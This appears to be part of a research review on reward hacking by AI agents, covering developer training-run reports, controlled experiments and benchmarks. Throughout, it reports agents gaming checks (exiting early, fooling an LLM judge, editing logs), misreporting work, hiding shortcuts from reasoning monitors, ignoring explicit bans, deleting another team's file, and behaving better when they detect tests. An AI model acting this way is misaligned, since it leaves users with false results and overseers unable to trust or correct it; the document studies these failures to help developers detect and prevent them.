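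Short experiments can miss gaming that appears late. If Helff and colleagues had stopped after 200 steps, they would have found no difference between their checks. They also tested two finished 32-billion-parameter models on 1,000 puzzles. Olmo 3 never listed the labels, but Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, listed them on 13 puzzles. Zhang's runs lasted 800 steps, so a late rise in gaming seems less likely for the MBPP loopholes, but these runs provide little evidence about larger models or longer tasks.

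For tool-use agents, these results suggest looking at what false passes have in common as well as counting them. Before training, a developer could sample 16 rollouts per task, as Zhang did, and apply a strict check to those that pass the weak one. If the false passes contain unrelated mistakes, such as a wrong date in one and a wrong amount in another, they may stay about as frequent during training. If in most of them the agent says "paid" without making a payment call, it has a shortcut that works on every invoice. None of these experiments trained an agent to change business records, so this prediction has not been tested directly.

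## What developers report from their own training runs

Developers sometimes find agents gaming the check in runs meant to produce a useful agent, and some publish what they find. These reports come closer to real conditions than most experiments, because the models are large, the tasks are varied and usually nobody planted the loophole. They are also less complete, because developers rarely run a control that differs only in having a better check, and rarely publish the check itself.

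### Template code in place of an answer

The most detailed report on a tool-use agent is Meta's *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). The team built a simulated smartphone with 101 tools and 12 apps, including email, chat and a calendar. They wrote a check for its tasks and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning experiments.

The check covers only write actions, the tool calls that change something or send a message, and compares them with a reference list written by a person. The agent can look things up any number of times. Fixed rules compare the parts of a call that must match exactly, such as the ID of the email being answered. For free text, a language model reads the user's request, the agent's text and the reference text, and judges whether the agent's text is equivalent to the reference.

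Gaia2's search tasks have only one write action, the message that gives the user the answer. In one of them, the agent has to find the contact with whom the user has the most calendar events. The rules have very little to test on such a task:

| Part of the check | What it requires | On a search task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool count | The same write tools, used equally often, as in the reference | Any single message to the user passes |
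| Exact comparison | Matching IDs and similar values | The message contains only free text |
| Order | No action before the ones it depends on | There is only one action |
| Timing | Actions on time, if the task sets a delay | Usually nothing to test |
| Judge | Text equivalent to the reference answer | The whole verdict depends on this |

During training, the agent began to put code-like strings into its messages, and they grew more complex over time. In the example that Froger and colleagues print, the agent writes that it can now count the events for each contact and introduces its findings, but a long run of template code, full of nested conditions and counters, appears where the name should be. Nothing runs this code, and the user learns nothing from it. The judge accepted the message anyway, and Froger and colleagues write that such outputs "overwhelmed" it.

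The judge was therefore the part that failed. A plain search for the right contact's name would probably have rejected the message.

The researchers also had the language model judge the style of the message, using the same test for every task. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further gaming. The agent learned the trick only under the first version of the check, which is fairly good evidence that the gap in that version caused the behaviour. But the report gives no rate of gaming for either version, so it is unclear how many correct answers the trick replaced. A later agent could also have learned to pass the check falsely in ways that look less odd than template code.

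An ordinary audit might well have missed the problem. Froger and colleagues' check combines rules with a language-model judge. They compared it with human labels on 450 rollouts by various models, and 99% of the rollouts it passed were correct. When a language model applied all the criteria by itself, only 53% of the rollouts it passed were correct. But the combined check relies almost entirely on the judge for search tasks, which make up a fifth of the 800 core tasks, so the overall figure could hide errors there. The rollouts also came from agents that were attempting the benchmark and had never been rewarded by the judge, so they had little reason to send it template code.

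Much like the auditors of τ²-bench, the researchers also tested the check on altered copies of the reference actions before using it. They point out that such tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated. They later tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, and 98% of the passes were right with each. These comparisons used the same 450 rollouts, so they don't show whether either model would have rejected the template code.

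### Coding agents that skipped the tests

The report that drew the most attention to the problem is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a large reasoning model that was training on programming tasks. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but it learned two tricks that could earn the reward without a working program. It could end the program early with the exit code that signals success, before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that makes the testing software skip a test.

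The grading software relied on a success signal, as an invoice check might rely on the message "payment accepted", but the agent could produce this signal itself. OpenAI's engineers then repaired the environments, meaning the tasks together with their tools, data and checks.

Both tricks worked on many tasks, which fits the explanation the controlled experiments suggest, that general shortcuts spread and unrelated bugs mostly don't. This is weak support, though, because developers would also notice one trick that appears on thousands of tasks much more easily than a thousand different bugs.

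In more recent reports, developers focus more on what the model has worked out about its grader. OpenAI now calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader in some way and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI found that a model's behaviour became more sensitive to those beliefs over one reinforcement learning run. An invoice agent of this kind might pay the invoice if it believed the check read the ledger, but write "paid" without paying it if it believed the check read the reply. A developer who tested it with a visible ledger check would then get a misleading result.

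An agent can game a check without such beliefs, and the one in the Gaia2 experiments may not have known that a judge existed. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a nonprofit research institute, finds that several sources describe exploits that are more complicated and take more steps than earlier ones. It also describes models that reason explicitly about fooling the grader.

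### Gaming that spread to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether a model that learns to game its checks also starts to misbehave in situations unrelated to those checks. Such misbehavior would go beyond the direct harm of gaming a check, such as the unpaid invoices left by an agent that learns to skip payments.

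Anthropic's researchers took a pretrained model and taught it about several ways to cheat on programming tests, rather than waiting for it to find them. They either trained it on invented documents that described the methods or mentioned the methods in the prompt. One method was the early exit that OpenAI had reported. Another was to return an object that compares as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on real programming environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because these methods worked there.

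The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, and at about the same time it began to do worse on tests of other conduct. In about half of its responses to simple questions, such as one about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to share its developer's aims. When the researchers had it work as a coding agent on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but some misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent.

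In some runs, the researchers used a technique they call inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that exploiting the checks was acceptable, for instance because it would help them understand the environments. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. Their explanation is that cheating against instructions also teaches a model to be the kind of system that breaks rules, while cheating with permission does not.

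This comparison is the strongest part of the study, because models in both kinds of run gamed the checks almost all the time and only the instructions differed. It suggests that the spread depends on what the behaviour means in context as well as on the reward. An invoice agent trained with either set of instructions would still leave the invoices unpaid, and the developer would still have to repair the check.

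The study tests what happens after a model has learned to cheat. Because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose environments where cheating worked, the percentages can't show how often an ordinary production run would reach that point.

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's production environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up the study at the UK government's AI Security Institute without using those environments. They found only part of the effect. They published their code, data and trained models, so other researchers can examine the checks as well as the results.

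### The follow-up with 80 real environments

Anthropic returned to the question in August 2026, after several incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary training, in which the company trained one of its larger models on 80 real environments with known loopholes. In some of them, monitoring had caught a model gaming the check during at least one real run. Reviewers had inspected the others and found that they could be gamed.

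The company then placed the trained model in simulated scenarios, some of which resembled the incidents. A second language model generated all the tool results, so no real system was at risk. The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated computers. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when it expected this to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

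The comparison with the earlier version shows that the model didn't always behave this way. But the pressure to score highly on difficult tasks during reinforcement learning might have made it more reckless even if all the checks had been sound. Anthropic could test this by repairing the 80 environments and training a second copy of the model on them for the same length of time. The public models are a poor substitute for this copy because they differ from the trained model in many other ways. The summary describes the misconduct without giving rates, so the size of the effect can't be compared with the 12% from the earlier study.

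The experiment also used 80 environments that all have loopholes, which is much worse than a normal training mix, so it is best read as an estimate of what could happen without quality control. Anthropic suspects that its own quality control prevented more serious incidents and that gaps in it contributed to the ones that occurred. Both claims are plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish either.

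In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that it could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can continue its task, had become less common in newer production models. It hypothesized, with some supporting evidence, that changes to the training environments caused this decline. Anthropic wrote that it had no warning from its pre-release audits of misconduct this severe.

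### Three days of training thrown away

The August report also describes gaming that arose on its own in a production run. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed two odd habits in Mythos Preview, a model it was training.

The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. Some training prompts did mention one, and on those tasks the notes had presumably helped to earn reward. Developers therefore can't assume that a habit will stay confined to the tasks that rewarded it. In *Spurious Tool Use*, by contrast, the needless searches mostly appeared only when the text that triggered them was present.

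The model's other habit was to game a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. Suppose the invoice agent's developer wants truthful confirmations and adds a reward for admitting uncertainty. The agent could earn it by attaching "I may have misread the account number" to every payment, even when it had read the number correctly. The company couldn't tell from the warnings which payments needed checking, so it would have to investigate every payment or ignore all the warnings.

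Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from a copy of the model saved three days earlier, before it had learned these habits. It had to go back because repairing a check doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. Training with the repaired check may eventually remove the habit, but only if the check gives such rollouts less reward than others. For example, even a sound set of tests might give full reward to a rollout that includes notes to a reviewer, as long as the notes don't harm the code.

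The company had been building tools to detect such problems since Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025. It had noticed only late in training that the model tended to game checks. By 2026 the company automatically reviewed all its environments before and during training runs. But its teams were producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide about each one the tools flagged.

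In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software that runs them, wrote a specification that every reward must follow, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During this period it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix.

That number counts environments rather than rollouts, and it includes broken tasks and configuration errors along with loopholes, so it doesn't measure how often agents gamed their checks. A broken task may reject every correct solution without offering anything to exploit. The true number of flawed environments could also be higher. Anthropic admits that its tools missed some flaws, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

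The company says that tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, along with environments that are vulnerable to cheating, contribute disproportionately to misconduct. If no honest rollout can pass a task, training can reinforce only false passes. Suppose invoice 308 is missing from the simulated records by mistake, and the check examines only the reply. An honest agent reports that it can't find the invoice and fails, while only rollouts that write "paid" anyway earn reward.

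### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Developers can also cause problems when they try to prevent gaming. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer may penalise rollouts that take shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which such a penalty accidentally applied to the written reasoning. This kind of penalty lowers the reward of a rollout that mentions a shortcut, but can miss one that takes the same shortcut without mentioning it.

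Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that did not lead to a production model. Over the course of training, words related to taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while the features of solutions that Google associates with gaming became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

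These numbers measure different things, but they can be combined. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts in early rollouts, there would be 126 in the same quantity of late rollouts. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the early shortcuts and about 80 of the late ones, leaving about 11 and 46 unmentioned. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about a tenth.

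Under this assumption, the 61% fall therefore can't be a fall in the number of shortcuts the model mentioned. The model may have used fewer such words each time it discussed a shortcut, or it may have stopped discussing shortcuts it didn't go on to take. In either case, at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts.

In a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that the penalty caused the decline in those mentions. It doesn't show why the shortcuts themselves became more common, because training with a check that has loopholes can cause that without any penalty on reasoning.

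Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It is apparently easy to train on this reasoning by accident. Anthropic found that it had also done this in a fraction of its own runs, and traced the mistake to several configuration errors. It has since added technical safeguards.

It is safer for developers of tool-use agents to penalise the behaviour itself, as Khalifa and colleagues did with changes to the puzzle files. A program can detect such changes even if the agent writes nothing about them.

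Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon, the production model, tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. That rarity may be good news, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the checks had loopholes.

### Which cases reach the public

Most of the gaming in these reports looks strange enough that a person reading a rollout would notice it. Examples include template code in a message to a user, notes to a nonexistent reviewer and programs that quit before their tests run. A false pass that resembles an ordinary mistake is much harder to spot. If the Gaia2 agent had learned to name a plausible but wrong contact in a tone that led the judge to pass it, the researchers might have attributed the error to poor counting. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent conspicuous tricks, and they may give developers too much confidence in reading a few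 rollouts.

Companies also choose what to publish and when. Anthropic's report followed public incidents and presents the company's investment in quality control as a major reason why its production models behave better. The details may all be accurate, but a developer that found gaming and had no similar improvement to describe might have published nothing. A developer that never looked would also have nothing to report. The number of reports therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's models game their checks more than those of a company that has published none.

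Developers keep most of their checks secret. Gaia2 is the exception. Froger and colleagues explain each part of its check, so readers can tell that the judge failed, not the rules. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell what the honesty reward measured, or whether a small change would have stopped the disclaimers. Companies have reason to keep their checks secret, because environments are expensive to build and a published loophole could end up in a later model's training data.

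Developers could publish more useful numbers without publishing the checks. They could sample passing rollouts from the beginning and end of a run and report what share of each sample a stricter check or a careful person rejects. Zhang made this comparison for the leaky MBPP tests. None of the production reports includes both figures. Google's figures come closest, but they measure how often the model mentioned its shortcuts and how often its solutions showed signs of gaming, not what fraction of its passes were false.

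## Tests of finished agents that are offered a shortcut

Outsiders rarely see a production training run, but anyone with access to a finished agent can give it a task with a flawed check and count how often it takes the shortcut. For the invoice agent, a tester might make the bank's tool slow and awkward, and have the check read a payment log that the agent can edit. The agent can pass by paying the invoice or by adding a line to the log. The tester keeps a separate record of real payments that the agent can't edit, repeats the task many times, and reports the share of rollouts in which the agent edited the log.

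The agent earns no reward in these tests because its training is over. It may take a shortcut out of a habit that training reinforced, or because of how it interpreted an unclear request. Many researchers call both cases reward hacking.

### Thirteen models on the same tasks

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models a command line, a Python interpreter and a folder of files. The tasks involved preparing data, searching server logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding records from scattered files. The instructions included nothing about cheating or monitoring. Thaman says the environment follows common practice in public benchmarks, where an agent can often read the checking program or find files that aren't in the task description.

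One program recomputed the right answers outside the agent's reach, and another searched the record of commands and files for shortcuts. On one log-search task, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two tool calls, while doing the search takes about eight. Its answers were right, so the rollout counted as both a success and an exploit. On another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero passed without doing the work. It read the checking program, saw that it required a model file but never opened it, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged rollouts by hand and agreed with 47 of the flags. A review of 50 unflagged rollouts found no missed shortcuts.

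These are the rates for eight of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder versions offered the same shortcuts, but an honest success took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder versions, though the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be significant individually. A shortcut rate of zero on easy tasks is weak evidence about the rate on hard ones.

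The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training on text, so neither of these explains the gap between 0.6% and 13.9%. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly with fine-tuning, and R1-Zero mainly with reinforcement learning and no prior fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap, because the fine-tuning that R1-Zero missed may have taught V3 to follow instructions in the ordinary way. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. A cleaner test would run the benchmark on copies of one model saved before and after reinforcement learning.

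Models from other companies differ in the same direction. OpenAI's four reasoning models took shortcuts in 6.8 to 11.8% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o. However, Thaman groups models by how large a part reinforcement learning played in their training, which outsiders can only estimate. Thaman also counts reinforcement learning as one component of the Claude 4.5 models' training, yet they took no shortcuts. What was rewarded and what other training the models received may matter as much as the amount of reinforcement learning.

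The stated sample sizes come to about 275 scored attempts per model, so V3's rate corresponds to about two attempts and R1-Zero's to about 38, a difference too large to be chance. The rates for separate kinds of task look less reliable. For example, the sample sizes seem to allow 60 to 70 attempts at data preparation, and V3's 0.4% of that is less than one attempt.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, where each task needs the file the previous one produced. Shortcuts were rare in chains of one or two tasks and somewhat more common up to four. At five they jumped to an average of 8.1%, then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. The agent can no longer verify its own work at that point, so faking it becomes more attractive.

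This is plausible, but a longer chain also gives an agent more chances to take a shortcut. An agent with a constant 1.7% chance per task would take at least one shortcut in about 8% of five-task chains. Each model also had only five chains of each length, so 8.1% is about five chains out of 65, too few to establish where the curve bends.

Thaman changed the environment by restricting access to files, protecting the grading code, rejecting malformed output, verifying each step and randomising intermediate results. Shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, a relative reduction of 87.7%. The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so these changes apparently avoided the false rejections that some of the hardened command-line checks produced. Part of the drop in shortcuts was automatic, since an agent can't copy from a file that is no longer there. The agents themselves were the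 same, and might take a different shortcut if they found one.

### Planted files and warnings

Those 13 models are no longer current. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) tested five newer ones on 89 command-line tasks. It added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each task's environment, and recorded every time an agent opened those files. With this method, introduced on text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), no person or language model has to judge whether the agent took the shortcut, but the method misses any shortcut that doesn't involve the added files.

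The researchers ran every task with five versions of the instructions, from no warning to a ban on reading the folder. The table gives the share of rollouts in which the agent opened a planted file:

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended ways to solve the task | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
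| Don't exploit a possible information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't open solution or test files | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read this folder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning in the second row the most realistic instruction, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was higher with the warning than without it, and fell substantially only when the instructions named the forbidden files.

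Opening a file isn't always misconduct, especially in the first row. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. In one rollout without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. Many users would be satisfied with that. The last two rows are better evidence of disobedience because the instructions there are explicit. Even so, in one rollout GLM-5.2 had already run the solution and test scripts when it reasoned that the ban covered reading them but not running them.

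Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, which agrees with Thaman's result. But half of the first openings came in the first quarter of the rollout, so many agents probably came across the folder while looking around rather than turning to it after failing to solve the task.

Warnings have had mixed results elsewhere too. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of artificial machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, 57.1% of the runs by seven agents counted as reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 rollouts. Without a warning, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Leaving out those passes lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The strictest warning, which listed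 the banned behaviours and set automatic failure as the penalty, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more with a warning than without one. The cheating that remained shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

How often an agent cheats on one of these tests doesn't show how often it cheats in general. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their agents on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by ignoring the description. The agents did so on 78 to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of coding agents, the same four cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 opened planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

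### What the newest models do

More encouraging results came out in December 2026. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported for TechRadar that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures appear to come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company. The tracker's reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

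OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, also reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

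These numbers support the comparison with rivals, but measuring how much the two companies' models have improved would require scores for their older models on the same scenarios. The 0.8% isn't comparable with o3's 11.8% on Thaman's benchmark because the tasks and the definition of cheating are different.

Gray Swan's definition is also broader than passing a check without doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it includes crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. An agent can do that kind of damage without fooling any check, much as the invoice agent could pay the supplier from an account it had no permission to use. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that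 they don't end up in training data. This makes the scores harder to train for, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how clear the instructions were.

Low rates of shortcut-taking could also mean that a model has become better at recognising tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious planted shortcut, which it took in 34% of rollouts. The rate fell to 7% when a line was added at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

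The line told Fable 5.2 that it was in a test, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the model recognises a test without being told. The model may also have taken the line as a hint to behave well, like the general warning in the planted-folder experiment. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 exploited an accidental weakness in the grading of a task that had no planted shortcut. After a couple of days' work, peralice's tentative view was that Fable 5.2 exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5, and differs mainly in how often it takes shortcuts that are recognisably planted. If that is right, tests with planted shortcuts make the newest models look more honest than they are.

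Anthropic also warns that models may behave differently in its own audits when they recognise an evaluation. It adds that one model may have a lower rate partly because the testers haven't found the version of the scenario most likely to make it fail.

### Disobedience or an unclear instruction

Some critics object that these tests count shortcuts that the agent had reason to think were allowed. A well-known chess experiment is open to this objection. The nonprofit Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than they were. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs, and that the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36% of 123 runs. Most people would take "win" to mean winning by the rules of chess, but an agent with access to a computer's files might take it more literally.

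In a different chess test, from November 2026, a model used an engine in all 20 games. When the instructions defined "your own ability", it used one in none of 5 games. The difference is far too large to be luck, but the model could still use an engine fairly often under the new instructions. If it did so in 45% of games, it would still play five games without one about 5% of the time.

The result fits two explanations equally well. The model may have misunderstood the instruction, since an agent that does everything through tools might count an engine as part of its ability, as an accountant might count a calculator. Or it may have known what the instruction meant and exploited its vagueness until the definition ruled that out. In both cases the model would stop once the rule was explicit. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask fresh copies of the model, before any game, whether an engine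 counts as their own ability under the original wording. If they said no and then used one anyway, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the models it tested showed awareness that their behaviour went against users' intentions, and disavowed cheating when asked about it. Agents on *BAITBENCH* also frequently submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. MIRI cites a test in which reward hacking was more frequent, at 95% instead of 80%, after a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, a result that misunderstanding alone would not easily explain.

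Clear rules also didn't prevent cheating in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Each cybersecurity task had explicit rules and a defined path to the solution, but all five models tried to get around them, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which made 67 attempts in 475 runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute cautions that cheating doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it ran code that contacted outside internet services and set off a security alert.

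Ambiguity therefore explains some of the shortcuts but not all of them. How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the test is for. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, argues that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. If the chess games were supposed to measure how well the model plays, all 20 games with an engine are useless, even if the model meant no harm. The same applies to a check that supplies rewards, because training reinforces a false pass whatever the agent believed. The model's understanding matters more for predicting how it will behave when the rules are clear, and the rates under explicit bans are a better guide to that.

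### Complaints from users

Testers choose scenarios that contain a shortcut, so the rates they measure don't show how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* instead collects complaints about agents in ordinary use, posted on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. The published collection contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, and a language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. The site acknowledges that nobody has verified the incidents.

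The 217 reports are 6.0% of the complaints. The percentage of tasks on which agents take shortcuts can't be calculated from this, because the site doesn't count all the tasks these users gave their agents, including those that went well. The number of complaints also depends on how many people use a product and how many of them post about it. Comparisons between labels are unreliable too, because users, like developers, are more likely to report conspicuous failures.

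The collection is more useful as a source of test scenarios. If a complaint describes an agent that reported a payment it never made, a tester could recreate the task with a protected ledger and measure how often several agents make the same false report.
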